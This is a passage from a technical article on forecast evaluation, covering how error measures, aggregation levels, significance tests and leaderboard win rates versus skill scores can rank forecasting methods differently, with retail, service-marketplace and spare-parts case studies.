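The means add up in all three cases, but the medians don't add up in any of them. When demands are independent or offset each other, high demand for one product often coincides with low demand for the other, which makes the total less skewed and moves its median towards the mean. When both products sell on the same days, the total is nearly as skewed as its parts, so the gap between its median and the sum of the separate medians is smallest.

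The conflict is much larger for the hundred sporadic items. Their medians add up to 0, but the median of their total is about 300. Expected MAE is lowest with a forecast of 0 for each item and about 300 for the total, so no set of forecasts that adds up can minimise it at both levels.

Kolassa advises planners to judge forecasts that must add up by squared error, or by MAE if demand is symmetric. Planners can instead drop the requirement that forecasts add up. Shop and warehouse forecasts serve different decisions, and Kolassa sees no reason why they should always be consistent. For example, the stock that covers demand on 95% of days in one warehouse need not equal the sum of such stocks in ten shops, because the shops rarely have their busiest days together.

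### What one bad day does to RMSE

Squared error gives large misses a lot of weight, which solves the problem of the zero forecast but is also its weakness. Suppose a product usually sells about 10 units a day. Over 28 days, model C misses by 2 units on 27 days and model D by 3. On the remaining day the shop sells 20 units, while C forecasts 10 and D forecasts 14. C has the lower RMSE, 2.73 against 3.16.

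Then suppose someone types 200 instead of 20 for that day. C's RMSE becomes 36.0 and D's 35.3, so D wins. The mistyped day contributes 99.7% of C's total squared error, and D's four extra units on that day outweigh C's better forecasts on all the others. By MAE, C stays ahead, with 8.7 against 9.5. The checklist of error measures in Hewamalage and colleagues marks RMSE as suited to intermittent demand but not to outliers, and MAE the other way round. *Big Data–Supply Chain Management Framework for Forecasting* (2023) advises planners to switch from MAE to RMSE if MAE gives biased forecasts, and to consider MAE if the data contain many outliers.

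A promotion can have the same effect on the score as a typing error, but the two need different treatment. If the shop really sold 200 units, the day should count, and a model that predicted the jump should get credit for it. Neither C nor D predicted it. They missed by 190 and 186 units, both would have left the shelf empty, and the four-unit difference is little help in choosing between them for the rest of the year. Planners can correct typing errors before scoring and score promotion days separately, then use RMSE to compare the models on ordinary days. Replacing RMSE with MAE would also keep one day from deciding the result, but a forecast of zero would again score best for the item that sells on three days in ten.

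## A service marketplace: near the top on the total, near the bottom on single customers

On the Walmart data, NHITS did well on single products and badly on their total. A simple method did the reverse at Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses hire independent technicians. In 2026, two Field Nation employees compared 25 forecasting methods on the monthly transaction value of 1,887 business customers over 67 months. The methods ranged from a textbook reference to neural networks and six large pretrained models. Each method forecast six months ahead from eight dates, three months apart.

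One of the 25 was the production baseline, a method the company already used. It takes the value from the same month last year and adjusts it for recent growth. If recent months were 10% above the same months a year earlier, its forecast for June is last June's value plus 10%.

The baseline came second of 19 methods on the market total, and no method was significantly better. On single customers it came 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. A finance team that needs the total would keep the baseline, but an account manager who needs forecasts for each customer would replace it.

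### Why last year's value suits the total

The customers buy in projects. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, a companion paper by Islam and Mohammed (2026), describes a slightly earlier version of the company's data, in which 73.5% of the monthly values per customer were zero or absent. If a customer spent $50,000 on a project last June, the baseline forecasts roughly $50,000 for this June, whether or not there is a new project. In the total, other customers' projects make up for the missing one, leaving mostly the seasonal pattern and the growth that the customers share.

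Suppose that a customer spends $m$ dollars a month on average, with a random variation of standard deviation $s$, and that every customer spends a fraction $a$ more in June. One method forecasts the customer's long-run average. Another repeats last June. For a group of $n$ independent customers, the expected squared errors on the group's June total are

$$\text{long-run average: } ns^2+(nam)^2,\qquad \text{last June: } 2ns^2$$

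The long-run average misses the June rise for every customer, and these misses all have the same sign, so they add up. Last June's value includes the rise, but it also includes last June's random variation, which doubles the random part of the error. With $m$ = $1,000, $s$ = $3,000 and $a$ = 20%, the RMSEs are:

| Customers in the group | Long-run average | Last June's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,007 | $4,243 |
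| 225 | $63,640 | $63,640 |
| 1,600 | $341,800 | $169,700 |

Last June's value is 41% worse for a single customer and about 50% better for all 1,600 together.

### Other possible explanations

The two rankings at Field Nation differed because the researchers left models trained across many customers out of the ranking for the total. According to the companion paper, they did so because a decision tree can't forecast much above the largest value in its training data, and the market total is about eight times the largest customer's value. When Islam and Mohammed trained tree models on single customers and used them to forecast the total, the forecasts were 30 to 50 times too low. Dividing each series by its own mean before training reduced the average error to 5.4% one month ahead. Models rescaled this way could therefore have competed on the total, although the paper doesn't claim that they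 are the most accurate choice there.

The missing methods don't explain the baseline's fall, because it also fell when the researchers kept the same methods and dates and changed only the level. It also fell when they scored by WAPE.

Weighting each customer by volume moved the baseline only from 23rd to 20th. The weights change how much each customer's error counts, but they don't let an overestimate for one customer cancel an underestimate for another, as happens in the total. The two rankings can therefore differ even though large customers make up most of both the weighted score and the total. In the example above, all customers have the same average spending, so volume weights have no effect, and last June's value stays 41% worse on the weighted score.

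### From one group to 625

To see where the ranking changes, the researchers divided the customers into groups by size, summed each group and ranked the methods on the group totals. They did this at five levels, from a single group to 625 groups of about three customers. The baseline's rank worsened at every step as the groups got smaller.

They then assigned customers to groups at random and used WAPE. The baseline ranked 2nd, 6th, 10th, 15th and 16th at the five levels. Its rank fell later than with groups sorted by size, because each random group contained some of the large customers, which made its demand steadier.

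The simplified example shows the same kind of switch. Last June's value wins in groups of more than 225 customers, so with 1,600 customers it loses once there are more than about seven groups. With many methods, each rival would overtake it at a different group size, producing a gradual fall like the one at Field Nation.

The researchers also simulated 45 data sets, varying how spiky each customer's demand was. As demand became spikier, the baseline went from first to last on single customers but stayed first or second on the total in 44 of the 45. When they made demand far spikier than at Field Nation, this difference began to disappear, because a few huge orders no longer cancelled out and the total became spiky too.

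### The same test on Walmart sales and Australian tourism

The researchers ran the same procedure on the M5 data, summed by month. They compared a baseline of the same type with six simple reference methods, then added five pretrained models to the comparison.

| Level | Series | Baseline's rank among 7 | Significantly better methods | Rank among 12 | Significantly better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
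| All sales | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Store | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Product and store | 30,449 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 11 |

Among the original seven methods, the baseline came fourth at both levels in between, the 30 series for categories in stores and the 70 series for departments in stores. Only FlowState, a pretrained model, beat it on the total. A damped form of exponential smoothing was best on single products. Pretrained models may have seen the public M5 data during training, which would make them look more accurate than they are, but the baseline was already last on single products before they were added.

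This result looks like the opposite of the M5 competition, where the winner's lead over exponential smoothing was largest on the totals. The results differ partly because the leading M5 models trained on all the products together and used prices and a calendar of events, while the first repeat included only simple methods. M5 also scored daily sales instead of monthly ones. However, Hewamalage and colleagues concluded that the leading 50 M5 teams' rankings on total sales tended to disagree with their rankings on single product-store series.

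The Australian tourism data contain 304 much steadier series, which count monthly visitor nights by region and purpose of travel. The baseline again came first of seven on the national total and last on the single series, but only one of the other six methods was significantly better than it on the single series. That fits the explanation, since steady series have little random variation to cancel. Significance is also harder to reach with a smaller data set, so the researchers drew several random samples of 304 series from the M5 data. Between three and six methods were still significantly better than the baseline.

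Changing the level of aggregation doesn't always change the winner. In *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) compared a carefully tuned LightGBM with a tuned neural model that tracks each item's state under the planned prices and promotions. They used nine data sets from four retailers, forecast each item in each store, and added up the forecasts. At store level and above, each model clearly beat the other in 33 comparisons. At item level, the neural model won 24 and LightGBM won 30.

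Neither of these models simply repeats last year's random variation, so neither has the baseline's particular weakness on small series. Averaging their forecasts gave the lowest error in 22 of 27 combinations of data set and type of total. In later periods not used for tuning, the averaged forecast was never the worst of the three, but it was best on only three of eight data sets.

### More wins, but a worse pooled error

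Counting wins and pooling errors also gave opposite results at Field Nation. The researchers call one customer at one forecast date a block, and 11,516 blocks had enough data to score. LightGBM had a lower RMSSE than the baseline on 7,443 of them, a win ratio of 65%. But when the researchers pooled the errors from all individual months, LightGBM was significantly worse.

If the pooled errors are in dollars, a few large customers could cause this conflict, as five series did in the 1982 competition. But it can also arise after scaling, even if every customer has the same influence. Suppose the baseline's RMSSE is 1.0 on every block, and LightGBM's is 0.8 where it wins and 1.3 where it loses.

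| | Baseline | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Share of blocks won | 35% | 65% |
| Mean RMSSE | 1.000 | 0.977 |
| Mean squared scaled error | 1.000 | 1.011 |

LightGBM wins on the first two scores and loses on the third. It gains 0.36 in squared error on a won block (1 − 0.64) and loses 0.69 on a lost block (1.69 − 1). It wins 1.83 blocks for each one it loses, so it falls behind when its average loss is more than 1.83 times its average gain. Here the loss is about 1.92 times the gain.

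The company's choice depends on the consequences of a large miss. If an account manager only needs a starting figure for each customer, being closer on 65% of the blocks may matter most. If a large miss leaves too few technicians for a big project, the pooled squared error better reflects the harm, provided the errors are in dollars.

### When almost every difference is significant

The researchers tested differences between methods with the Diebold-Mariano test, a standard test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate. For each forecast month it takes the difference between the two methods' squared errors. In its simplest form, with $n$ independent differences, an average of $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of $s_d$, the test statistic is

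$$z=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

A value beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant. The statistic grows with the square root of $n$, so any real difference becomes significant once $n$ is large enough. Eight dates with six months each give 48 differences on the market total, while 11,516 blocks give 69,096 on single customers. If one method's average advantage were 1% of the standard deviation of the differences, the statistic would be 0.07 on the total, 2.6 on the customers, and 11.8 on the M5 product-store series, which has 1,395,906 differences.

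On the total, an advantage would have to be about 28% of the standard deviation to reach significance, so the lack of a significantly better method is weak evidence that the baseline was as good as the others. The finding that 19 methods beat the baseline on single customers is firmer, but it doesn't show that their advantage is large enough to matter. For large panels, the researchers recommend reporting how far apart the methods' ranks are as well as p-values.

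The simple formula also treats each customer as independent evidence, but a recession or a holiday affects many customers in the same month. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues developed tests that allow for these shared shocks in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (2020). When they compared the OECD's and the IMF's growth forecasts for 29 countries, they found strong evidence that the differences in accuracy moved together across countries.

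Even weak dependence between customers has a large effect in a big panel. Each Field Nation date has about 1,440 customers. If the differences for any two customers in a month have a correlation of 0.01, those 1,440 customers carry only as much information as 94 independent ones, and adding more customers could never raise this above 100. The statistic of 2.6 would fall to 0.67.

Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, show how much this can change a comparison on BOOM, a benchmark built from data that companies collect to monitor their software. When they counted its 2,554 series as independent, all nine adjacent pairs in the top ten differed significantly. When they grouped the series into 23 domains and treated each domain as one source of evidence, only five pairs did.

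Errors also depend on each other over time. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, found that the Diebold-Mariano test gets worse at detecting real differences as this dependence grows, and that beyond a certain point it detects differences that don't exist. Field Nation's forecasts start every three months and run for six, so most months appear in two sets of forecasts. In the M5 repeat, the researchers spaced the dates so the forecasts no longer overlapped, and the baseline's ranks did not change.

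### Different winners for different kinds of demand

Field Nation's researchers sorted the 11,516 blocks into four classes by how often a customer bought and how much the amounts varied. Smooth customers buy regularly in similar amounts, erratic ones regularly in varying amounts, intermittent ones rarely in similar amounts, and lumpy ones rarely in varying amounts. The classification used only data from before each forecast date.

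| Class | Blocks | Best method | Its RMSSE | Baseline's RMSSE | Baseline's rank of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 4,074 | NHITS | 0.803 | 1.054 | 22 |
| Erratic | 4,295 | DeepAR | 0.700 | 1.029 | 23 |
| Intermittent | 579 | IMAPA | 1.199 | 1.447 | 24 |
| Lumpy | 2,568 | DeepAR | 0.870 | 1.168 | 24 |

DeepAR wins over all blocks but leads in only two classes. IMAPA, a method designed for intermittent demand, leads on the intermittent customers, but these account for only 5% of the blocks, so they have little influence on an overall average. A test on the pooled data can miss such differences, because two methods can have the same overall average when one is better on smooth customers and the other is better by the same margin on lumpy ones. Akgun and colleagues therefore also provide a test of whether two forecasters are equally accurate within every group.

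The baseline ranks near the bottom in all four classes of customer demand, so differences between the classes don't explain its poor rank, but they do matter for choosing a replacement.

The ranking changed again when the researchers scored prediction intervals. These are ranges meant to contain the actual value a stated share of the time. The rank correlation between accuracy and interval quality was 0.39 over all blocks and 0.02 on intermittent customers. The deployed system's 95% ranges contained the actual value 92% of the time for smooth customers but about 74% for lumpy and intermittent ones.

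### Choosing a model for each customer

If different methods suit different customers, a company can try to pick a method for each one. Fildes (1989), in *Evaluation of Aggregate and Individual Forecast Method Selection Rules*, called this individual selection, as opposed to aggregate selection, which applies one method to every series.

For each customer, Field Nation's system scores the candidate methods on earlier forecast dates, removes those with too much bias or too few scores, and averages the forecasts of the three with the lowest mean RMSSE. The researchers replayed this rule on the 5,832 blocks that had at least three earlier dates and compared it with always using the baseline and with choosing the best single method for each block in hindsight.

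| Policy | Mean RMSSE | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline | 0.946 | 0% |
| Field Nation's rule | 0.724 | 55% |
| Best method with hindsight | 0.540 | 100% |

The rule beat the baseline on 77% of the blocks. Measured by MASE, it closed 49% of the gap instead of 55%. The mistaken denominator described earlier had made this rule look worse than doing nothing.

Choosing a method separately for each customer accounts for only a small part of this gain. Always using DeepAR, with the baseline for customers whose history was too short, closed 52% of the gap, and the best method that could forecast for every customer closed 54%. Individual selection therefore added about one to three percentage points, or at most 0.011 of RMSSE. On lumpy customers, DeepAR alone did better than the selection rule. The baseline had ranked 23rd of 25 on single customers, so nearly any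 good method would have closed much of the gap.

The 100% end of the scale isn't a realistic target, because picking the lowest of 25 errors afterwards would look better than any fixed choice even if all the methods were equally good. The rule averages three forecasts, which often reduces errors by itself, so the replay doesn't show how much of the rule's small advantage over DeepAR came from selection.

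Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, tested when it helps to choose a forecasting method separately for each series. They used 998 monthly series from an earlier forecasting competition and twelve methods, including the naive forecast, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. Individual selection worked best within groups of similar series, such as those with a trend or a seasonal pattern, and when the methods' relative performance was stable over time. It can't help if one method is best for every series, and can help only a little if the methods produce similar forecasts.

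Stable accuracy is hard to count on. Iyer and Dabbeeru tuned their models on earlier periods and checked each change on a later one. The improvements in the earlier and later periods had a correlation of 0.29 for the neural model and only 0.05 for LightGBM. Choosing settings differs from choosing between methods, but both rely on past accuracy continuing.

The Field Nation study's authors work for the company and score its system on private data, which is a clear weakness. They had little reason to rank their own baseline 23rd, but more reason to make the selection rule look good. They published their code, and on the public M5 data the same rule closed 65% of the gap between the baseline and the best choice in hindsight, or 61% when the forecasts didn't overlap. These repeats support the baseline's fall in rank and the value of replacing it. They used only 7 or 12 methods, so they don't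 support the ranking of all 25, which still comes from one firm.

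## Leaderboards for pretrained forecasting models: counting wins

At Field Nation, LightGBM beat the baseline on 65% of the blocks but had the larger pooled error. Several public leaderboards rank forecasting models by counting wins like these. Most of the entries are pretrained models, which a company or laboratory trains once on a large mixture of series. They then forecast new series without further training. A retailer can easily run one on its own sales history, but has to choose which of several dozen to try.

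*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 forecasting tasks built from 96 public data sets. Twenty of the data sets come from retail, including the M5 data and sales at the drugstore chain Rossmann. The rest cover energy, cloud computing, economics, health, transport and nature. Each task fixes the data, the horizon and the past dates from which the models forecast. Data sets with fewer than ten series get up to 20 dates, and data sets with more than 2,000 series get one. The M5 data supply three tasks (daily, weekly and monthly sales) with one date each, although Ma and Fildes found that the ranking of M5 models could change from month to month.

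Every task has the same influence on the final scores, so the 30,490 series of the daily M5 task together count as much as the seven series of daily orders at Rohlik, an online grocer.

### From 100 tasks to two numbers

A model's error on a task is its MASE, here scaled by the seasonal naive forecast's past errors and averaged over series and dates. For forecasts of ranges, Shchur and colleagues use the scaled quantile loss (SQL), which extends MASE from the median to nine quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that demand should stay below 90% of the time.

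Write $E_{r,j}$ for the error of model $j$ on task $r$, $R$ for the number of tasks and $M$ for the number of models. The average win rate is the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task, with a tie counting as half a win:

$$W_j=\frac{1}{R(M-1)}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k\neq j}\left(\mathbf{1}[E_{r,j}<E_{r,k}]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[E_{r,j}=E_{r,k}]\right)$$

The skill score starts from the ratio of the model's error to the seasonal naive forecast's error on each task, $E_{r,\beta}$. It limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, takes the geometric mean over all tasks and subtracts it from 1:

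$$S_j=1-\exp\left(\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{E_{r,j}}{E_{r,\beta}};\,0.01,\,100\right)\right)$$

A skill score of 40% means that the model's errors are typically 40% smaller than the baseline's. An error 100 times the baseline's on one task raises the geometric mean over 100 tasks by 4.7%, and because of the limits, a larger error raises it no further.

The choice of baseline doesn't affect the order of the models as long as no ratio reaches a limit. The geometric mean of the ratios equals the geometric mean of the model's errors divided by that of the baseline's errors, and this divisor is the same for every model. With an arithmetic mean of the ratios, the baseline can change the order. Suppose model A has errors of 2 and 6 on two tasks and model B has errors of 4 and 4. With a baseline whose errors are 2 and 8, the mean ratios are 0.875 for A and 1.25 for B, so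 A ranks first. With a baseline whose errors are 8 and 2, they are 1.625 for A and 1.25 for B, so B ranks first. A ranks first in both cases if the geometric mean is used. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, uses the same two scores but takes the last observed value as its baseline, which changes every skill score but not the order.

Shchur and colleagues added the skill score because the win rate ignores the size of the differences between models and changes when new models join the benchmark. Switching to average rank would not help, since they prove that it always ranks models in the same order as the average win rate.

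To compare two models directly, they use one as the other's only rival, or as its baseline. They then draw 100 tasks at random with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. If the interval for a win rate lies entirely above 50%, the lead would probably survive a different choice of tasks. In their first results, Amazon's Chronos-2 was clearly ahead of every other model, but they could not tell which of the next two, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, was better.

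These intervals are probably too narrow, because the procedure treats the three M5 tasks as unrelated. If all 100 tasks were independent, the win rate between two equally good models would usually be within about 10 points of 50%. Sikder and Pillutla group the tasks into 39 families of related data. If the families were equal in size and the same model won every task in a family, the margin would be about 16 points. With this grouping, they estimate that the leaderboard can reliably detect a gap of 7.5 points in average win rate. Adjacent models in the top ten are typically 2.1 points apart, and none of the nine adjacent pairs differs significantly.

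### Two orders for the same forecasts

*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) gives the September 2026 fev-bench scores of 21 pretrained models and the seasonal naive forecast, using SQL as the error. These are some of the rows, with each model's rank among the 22.

| Model | Skill score | Place | Average win rate | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3.0 | 48.7% | 1 | 86.8% | 1 |
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 2 | 81.2% | 2 |
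| t0-beta | 46.7% | 3 | 78.8% | 3 |
| TiRex-2 | 45.5% | 4 | 77.7% | 4 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 43.1% | 8 (tied) | 61.7% | 12 |
| TiRex | 42.6% | 11 | 69.8% | 8 |
| TabPFN-TS | 41.5% | 14 | 56.1% | 18 |
| FlowState | 39.9% | 18 | 59.3% | 14 (tied) |
| Seasonal naive | 0.0% | 22 | 12.9% | 22 |

The first four places are the same under both scores. Further down, TabPFN-TS and FlowState swap places, probably because TabPFN-TS can use information known in advance, such as planned promotions, while FlowState uses only past values of the series. Meyer and colleagues also give scores for the 42 tasks that include such information, so the scores for the other 58 can be calculated.

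| Model | Skill, 42 tasks | Win rate, 42 tasks | Skill, other 58 | Win rate, other 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-TS | 42.5% | 65.8% | 40.8% | 49.1% |
| FlowState | 36.7% | 61.1% | 42.1% | 58.0% |

TabPFN-TS leads by 5.8 points of skill on the 42 tasks and trails by 1.3 points on the other 58. But in win rate, it leads by less than five points on the 42 tasks and trails by nine on the 58. Many models have nearly the same error on the 58 tasks, so a model with a slightly larger error loses to several others at once. The 42 tasks matter more to a retailer that plans promotions, so the skill score is the better guide here.

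The scores can differ more sharply. In the first fev-bench results, the automatic exponential smoothing method AutoETS had an SQL win rate of 33.0%, above LightGBM's 31.8% and the seasonal naive forecast's 19.6%. But its skill score was −26.8%, meaning its errors were typically 27% larger than the seasonal naive forecast's, while LightGBM's were 21% smaller. Because the ratios are capped, AutoETS must have done worse than the baseline on at least six tasks. Its skill score for point forecasts was 2.3%, so it failed mainly on its forecast ranges. On GIFT-Eval, a larger leaderboard that sorts by average rank, Sikder and Pillutla found a model in 43rd place that would be 7th by geometric mean.

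### Winning on nine products out of ten

The win rate ignores how much a model wins or loses by and how much each product sells. Suppose a shop has ten products and model A has the same NRMSE on all of them. Model B's NRMSE is 2% smaller than A's on nine products and 40% larger on the tenth, which makes up 60% of the volume. B's win rate is 90%, but its volume-weighted average NRMSE is about 23% higher than A's.

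B wins on nine products out of ten, a win ratio of 90%. The geometric mean of the error ratios is

$$(0.98^9\times1.40)^{1/10}=1.016$$

so by this score B is 1.6% worse. By volume-weighted NRMSE, the ratio is 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 1.40 = 1.232, and B is 23% worse.

The geometric mean correctly puts B behind, but it greatly understates how much worse B is, because it gives the tenth product one tenth of the weight. It would put B ahead if B were only 15% worse on that product, whereas with volume weights B falls behind once it is 1.4% worse. Neither fev-bench score uses volume, so a shop that earns most of its money from a few products can't tell from either how well a model is likely to do for it.

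### Circles and near copies

Win counts can also fail to produce an order at all. The errors of three models on three products might be:

| Product | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A beats B on products 1 and 3, B beats C on products 1 and 2, and C beats A on products 2 and 3, so each model beats one rival and loses to the other. A planner who compares A with B and then tests the winner against C will choose C, while one who starts with B and C will choose A. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use several measures, combines data sets with a method that works only if the comparisons contain no such circles.

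Averaging each model's win rates against the other models removes the circular ranking and gives all three models 0.50. But this average depends on which other models are included. Suppose someone adds a near copy of C whose errors are 1% larger on every product.

| Model | Average win rate before | Average win rate after | Geometric mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.82 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.82 |
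| A | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.82 |
| Near copy of C | – | 0.33 | 1.84 |

The three original forecasts haven't changed, but they are now clearly ranked instead of tied. C gains because it beats its copy on every product. B usually beats C, so it usually beats the copy too, while A usually loses to both C and the copy. The geometric mean doesn't change, because it uses only a model's own errors and the fixed baseline's.

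Near copies are common on real leaderboards because developers often submit one model in several sizes. The September table contains five sizes of Toto-2.0, and *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) introduced another family of four models in October. Chronos-2's win rate fell from 91.4% in the first fev-bench results to 81.2% in September 2026 because it had stronger rivals. Its skill score was 47.3% both times.

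Adding a model to a leaderboard can also reverse the order of two others that nobody has rerun. On 14 October 2026, ChakraTS was second on fev-bench with a win rate of 85.39%, and TimesFM-3 was third with 85.26%. After someone submitted a small, unrelated model, their rates fell to 84.66% and 84.91%, which put TimesFM-3 ahead. The new model must have beaten ChakraTS on more tasks than it beat TimesFM-3. Sikder and Pillutla replayed the histories of four leaderboards and found 43 such reversals within the top ten, in 31 of 226 updates. When they added near copies of existing entries one at a time, the order of the top ten changed in 42 of 128 cases on GIFT-Eval and 8 of 40 on fev-bench.

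*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* rejected rankings in 2006, partly because they depend on the number of methods compared. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) adds that an average rank treats a drop from first to fifth place the same as a drop from 21st to 25th, which is usually negligible.

### The case for counting wins

Win rates still have some use despite these weaknesses. When wins are counted on single series, the choice of denominator doesn't matter, because dividing both models' errors by the same number doesn't change which is smaller. When wins are counted on whole tasks with many series, as on fev-bench, the denominators affect each task's average and can change which model wins.

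Counting also limits the influence of any one data set better than the geometric mean does. Sikder and Pillutla examined all 45 pairs of models in the top ten of GIFT-Eval. Under the geometric mean, a single data set accounted for more than half of the estimated variance in 28 pairs, and it was most often a solar power data set. Under average rank, this happened in only 3 pairs. Because of this concentration, the usual significance tests found false differences about 16% of the time under the geometric mean, instead of the intended 5%. The stability of counts is consistent with Armstrong and Collopy's 1992 finding that Percent Better was the most reliable of six measures.

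A win ratio is also easy to explain to a manager, and it shows how widely a gain is spread across tasks. Suppose one model cuts the current model's error by 2% on each of 100 tasks, while another cuts it by a third on five tasks and matches the current model on the other 95. Both have a skill score of 2% against the current model. With ties counted as half a win, the first has a win ratio of 100% and the second has 52.5%. A planner who expects to add new products has good reason to prefer the first. The second is worth choosing only if the shop's products resemble those in the five tasks.

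Developers sometimes have to choose between winning on more tasks and reducing the average error more. *A Verifier from the Past* (2026) studies how to improve pretrained models by using more computation for each forecast. One setting beat the plain TiRex-2 on 64 fev-bench tasks and lost on 27. Another won on 54 and lost on 39 but reduced the average error more.

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) reports a third measure, "improvability", which covers some of what the other two miss. It is the average gap between a model's error and the lowest error that any model achieved on the same task. On MASE, the Chronos-2 model scored 4.5% and the next best model, TimesFM-2.5, scored 10.5%. In the example with ten products, if the gap is a share of the model's own error, A's improvability is 1.8% and B's is 2.9%, so A is ahead despite its nine losses. But improvability also depends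 on which models are compared, because a new model with the lowest error on a task widens every other model's gap there.

### What the winners had to beat

Several people who built fev-bench also built Amazon's Chronos-2, which came first in the benchmark's original results. By September, Google's TimesFM-3.0 had overtaken Chronos-2 on both scores, so the benchmark doesn't seem to favour Chronos-2 strongly. More generally, such comparisons may be unfair to the statistical methods they include.

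Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, advises companies to ask which statistical methods a developer compared against and how it tuned them. Studies often use weak versions or leave out combinations of several methods, which are among the strongest simple forecasts. Fev-bench includes such a combination, but Shchur and colleagues gave the statistical methods only the last 1,000 values of each series and stopped them after six hours on a task. The combination ran out of time on four tasks, where its results were counted as seasonal naive forecasts.

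The time limit can't explain the gap. The combination's skill score for ranges was 20.7%. If it had halved the seasonal naive forecast's error on all four tasks, its score would have risen only to about 23%, still below the 33.4% of the weakest of the nine pretrained models. The effect of the shorter history is harder to judge. Sikder and Pillutla ran four pretrained models on 70 GIFT-Eval tasks, first with their documented history lengths and then with only 512 values. The shorter history raised two models' errors by 15%, more than the 11.8% that separated the top ten entries. Statistical methods may respond differently.

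Hyndman also warns that developers may have trained their models on the test data. Of 401 data sets used in work on 22 pretrained models, only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. On fev-bench, developers must declare such overlaps, though the rule relies on their honesty. The organisers then replace the affected scores with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older model. They did this for Moirai-2.0 on 28 of the 100 tasks.

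Hyndman therefore recommends that companies test models on their own data with a rolling-origin evaluation and include the running costs in the comparison. An average over many fields can hide large differences between businesses, even within retail. When Meyer and colleagues gave their smaller model, t0-alpha, the planned promotions, holidays and opening days at Rossmann, its quantile loss on daily sales fell by 43%. On the weekly and monthly M5 sales, adding prices and calendar events changed the loss by less than 2% in either direction.

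## A spare-parts operator: the lowest errors did not give the best service

Leaderboards measure only forecast error, but planners use forecasts to decide how much stock to hold. The textbook *Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Boylan and Syntetos, 2021) therefore separates accuracy measures from measures of the resulting stock and service. In September 2026, Chin and colleagues published both kinds of score for 38 methods on a spare-parts supplier's live contract. Methods with low errors tended to give poor service.

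The contract rewards complete orders. If a customer orders five parts and one is missing, the whole order counts as a failure. If each part is in stock 90% of the time, independently of the others, an order for five parts is complete only 59% of the time.

The data cover 4,021 parts over 81 months, the last 12 of which are the test period. About 70% of the monthly figures are zero, and a new delivery takes six months to arrive. The researchers measured service on 20,330 real orders for 3,828 of the parts. The orders came from 41 platforms, the company's name for the fleets of equipment it supports. The methods include the naive forecast and moving averages, which the company uses, as well as Croston's method, neural networks and four pretrained models.

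### From a forecast to a stock level

The researchers fed every method's forecasts into the same stocking rule. Once a month, the company orders enough of each part to bring its stock, including units already on order, up to a target $S$. An order placed today arrives in six months, and the next chance to order is a month later, so the target has to cover seven months of demand:

$$S=\hat\mu\,(L+R)+z\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{L+R}$$

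Here $L$ is the delivery time of six months, $R$ is the one month between reviews and $\hat\mu$ is the average monthly forecast. The second term, the safety stock, depends on $\hat\sigma$, the method's own estimate of how much monthly demand varies. It grows only with the square root of the period because months of high and low demand partly cancel out. The safety factor $z$ is 0.84 for a service target of 80% and 1.28 for 90%. These values assume normally distributed demand, which spare parts don't have, so actual service can be far from the target.

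Suppose a method forecasts 0.5 units a month for a part, with a $\hat\sigma$ of 1.2. At the 80% target, $S$ is 3.5 + 0.84 × 1.2 × 2.65, or 6.2 units. If another method forecasts 0.9 units with the same $\hat\sigma$, $S$ is 9.0. The extra 0.4 units a month adds 2.8 units of stock, the same as raising the first method's service target from 80% to 96%.

The researchers then replayed the real orders. Each part starts with $S$ units on the shelf and nothing on order. Each month, deliveries arrive first and customers' orders follow in a fixed sequence. If every line of an order is in stock, the parts leave the shelf. Otherwise the order fails, uses no stock and isn't held for the next delivery. The company then reorders up to the target. The first reorder can't arrive before the seventh month, so the starting stock has to cover the first six.

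More stock usually completes more orders, but not always. Suppose one customer orders three units of a part and then three others order one each. With two units in stock, the first order fails and the next two succeed. With three in stock, the first order takes everything and the other three fail.

### Higher errors, more complete orders

Chin and colleagues ranked the methods by MASE and by the share of complete orders, at a service target of 80%. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.555, with a 95% interval from −0.78 to −0.26. It stayed between −0.61 and −0.48 for every target from 70% to 95%. Several methods are nearly identical, such as the three kinds of moving average. When the researchers kept one method from each of eight classes, the correlation was −0.88, though eight methods are too few to estimate it precisely.

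| Method | MASE | Rank of 38 | Complete orders | Stock (naive = 1) | Platforms with at least 80% complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.803 | 1 | 55.8% | 0.96 | 12% |
| Chronos-Bolt-small | 0.895 | 3 | 56.7% | 0.54 | 2% |
| TimesFM | 1.044 | 8 | 54.4% | 0.37 | 2% |
| Naive | 1.147 | 11 | 62.7% | 1.00 | 15% |
| TSB | 1.512 | 15 | 79.3% | 1.22 | 56% |
| Moirai | 3.321 | 34 | 71.9% | 1.38 | 54% |
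| Croston's method | 3.382 | 35 | 85.8% | 1.42 | 88% |
| ADIDA | 3.548 | 37 | 90.6% | 1.49 | 93% |

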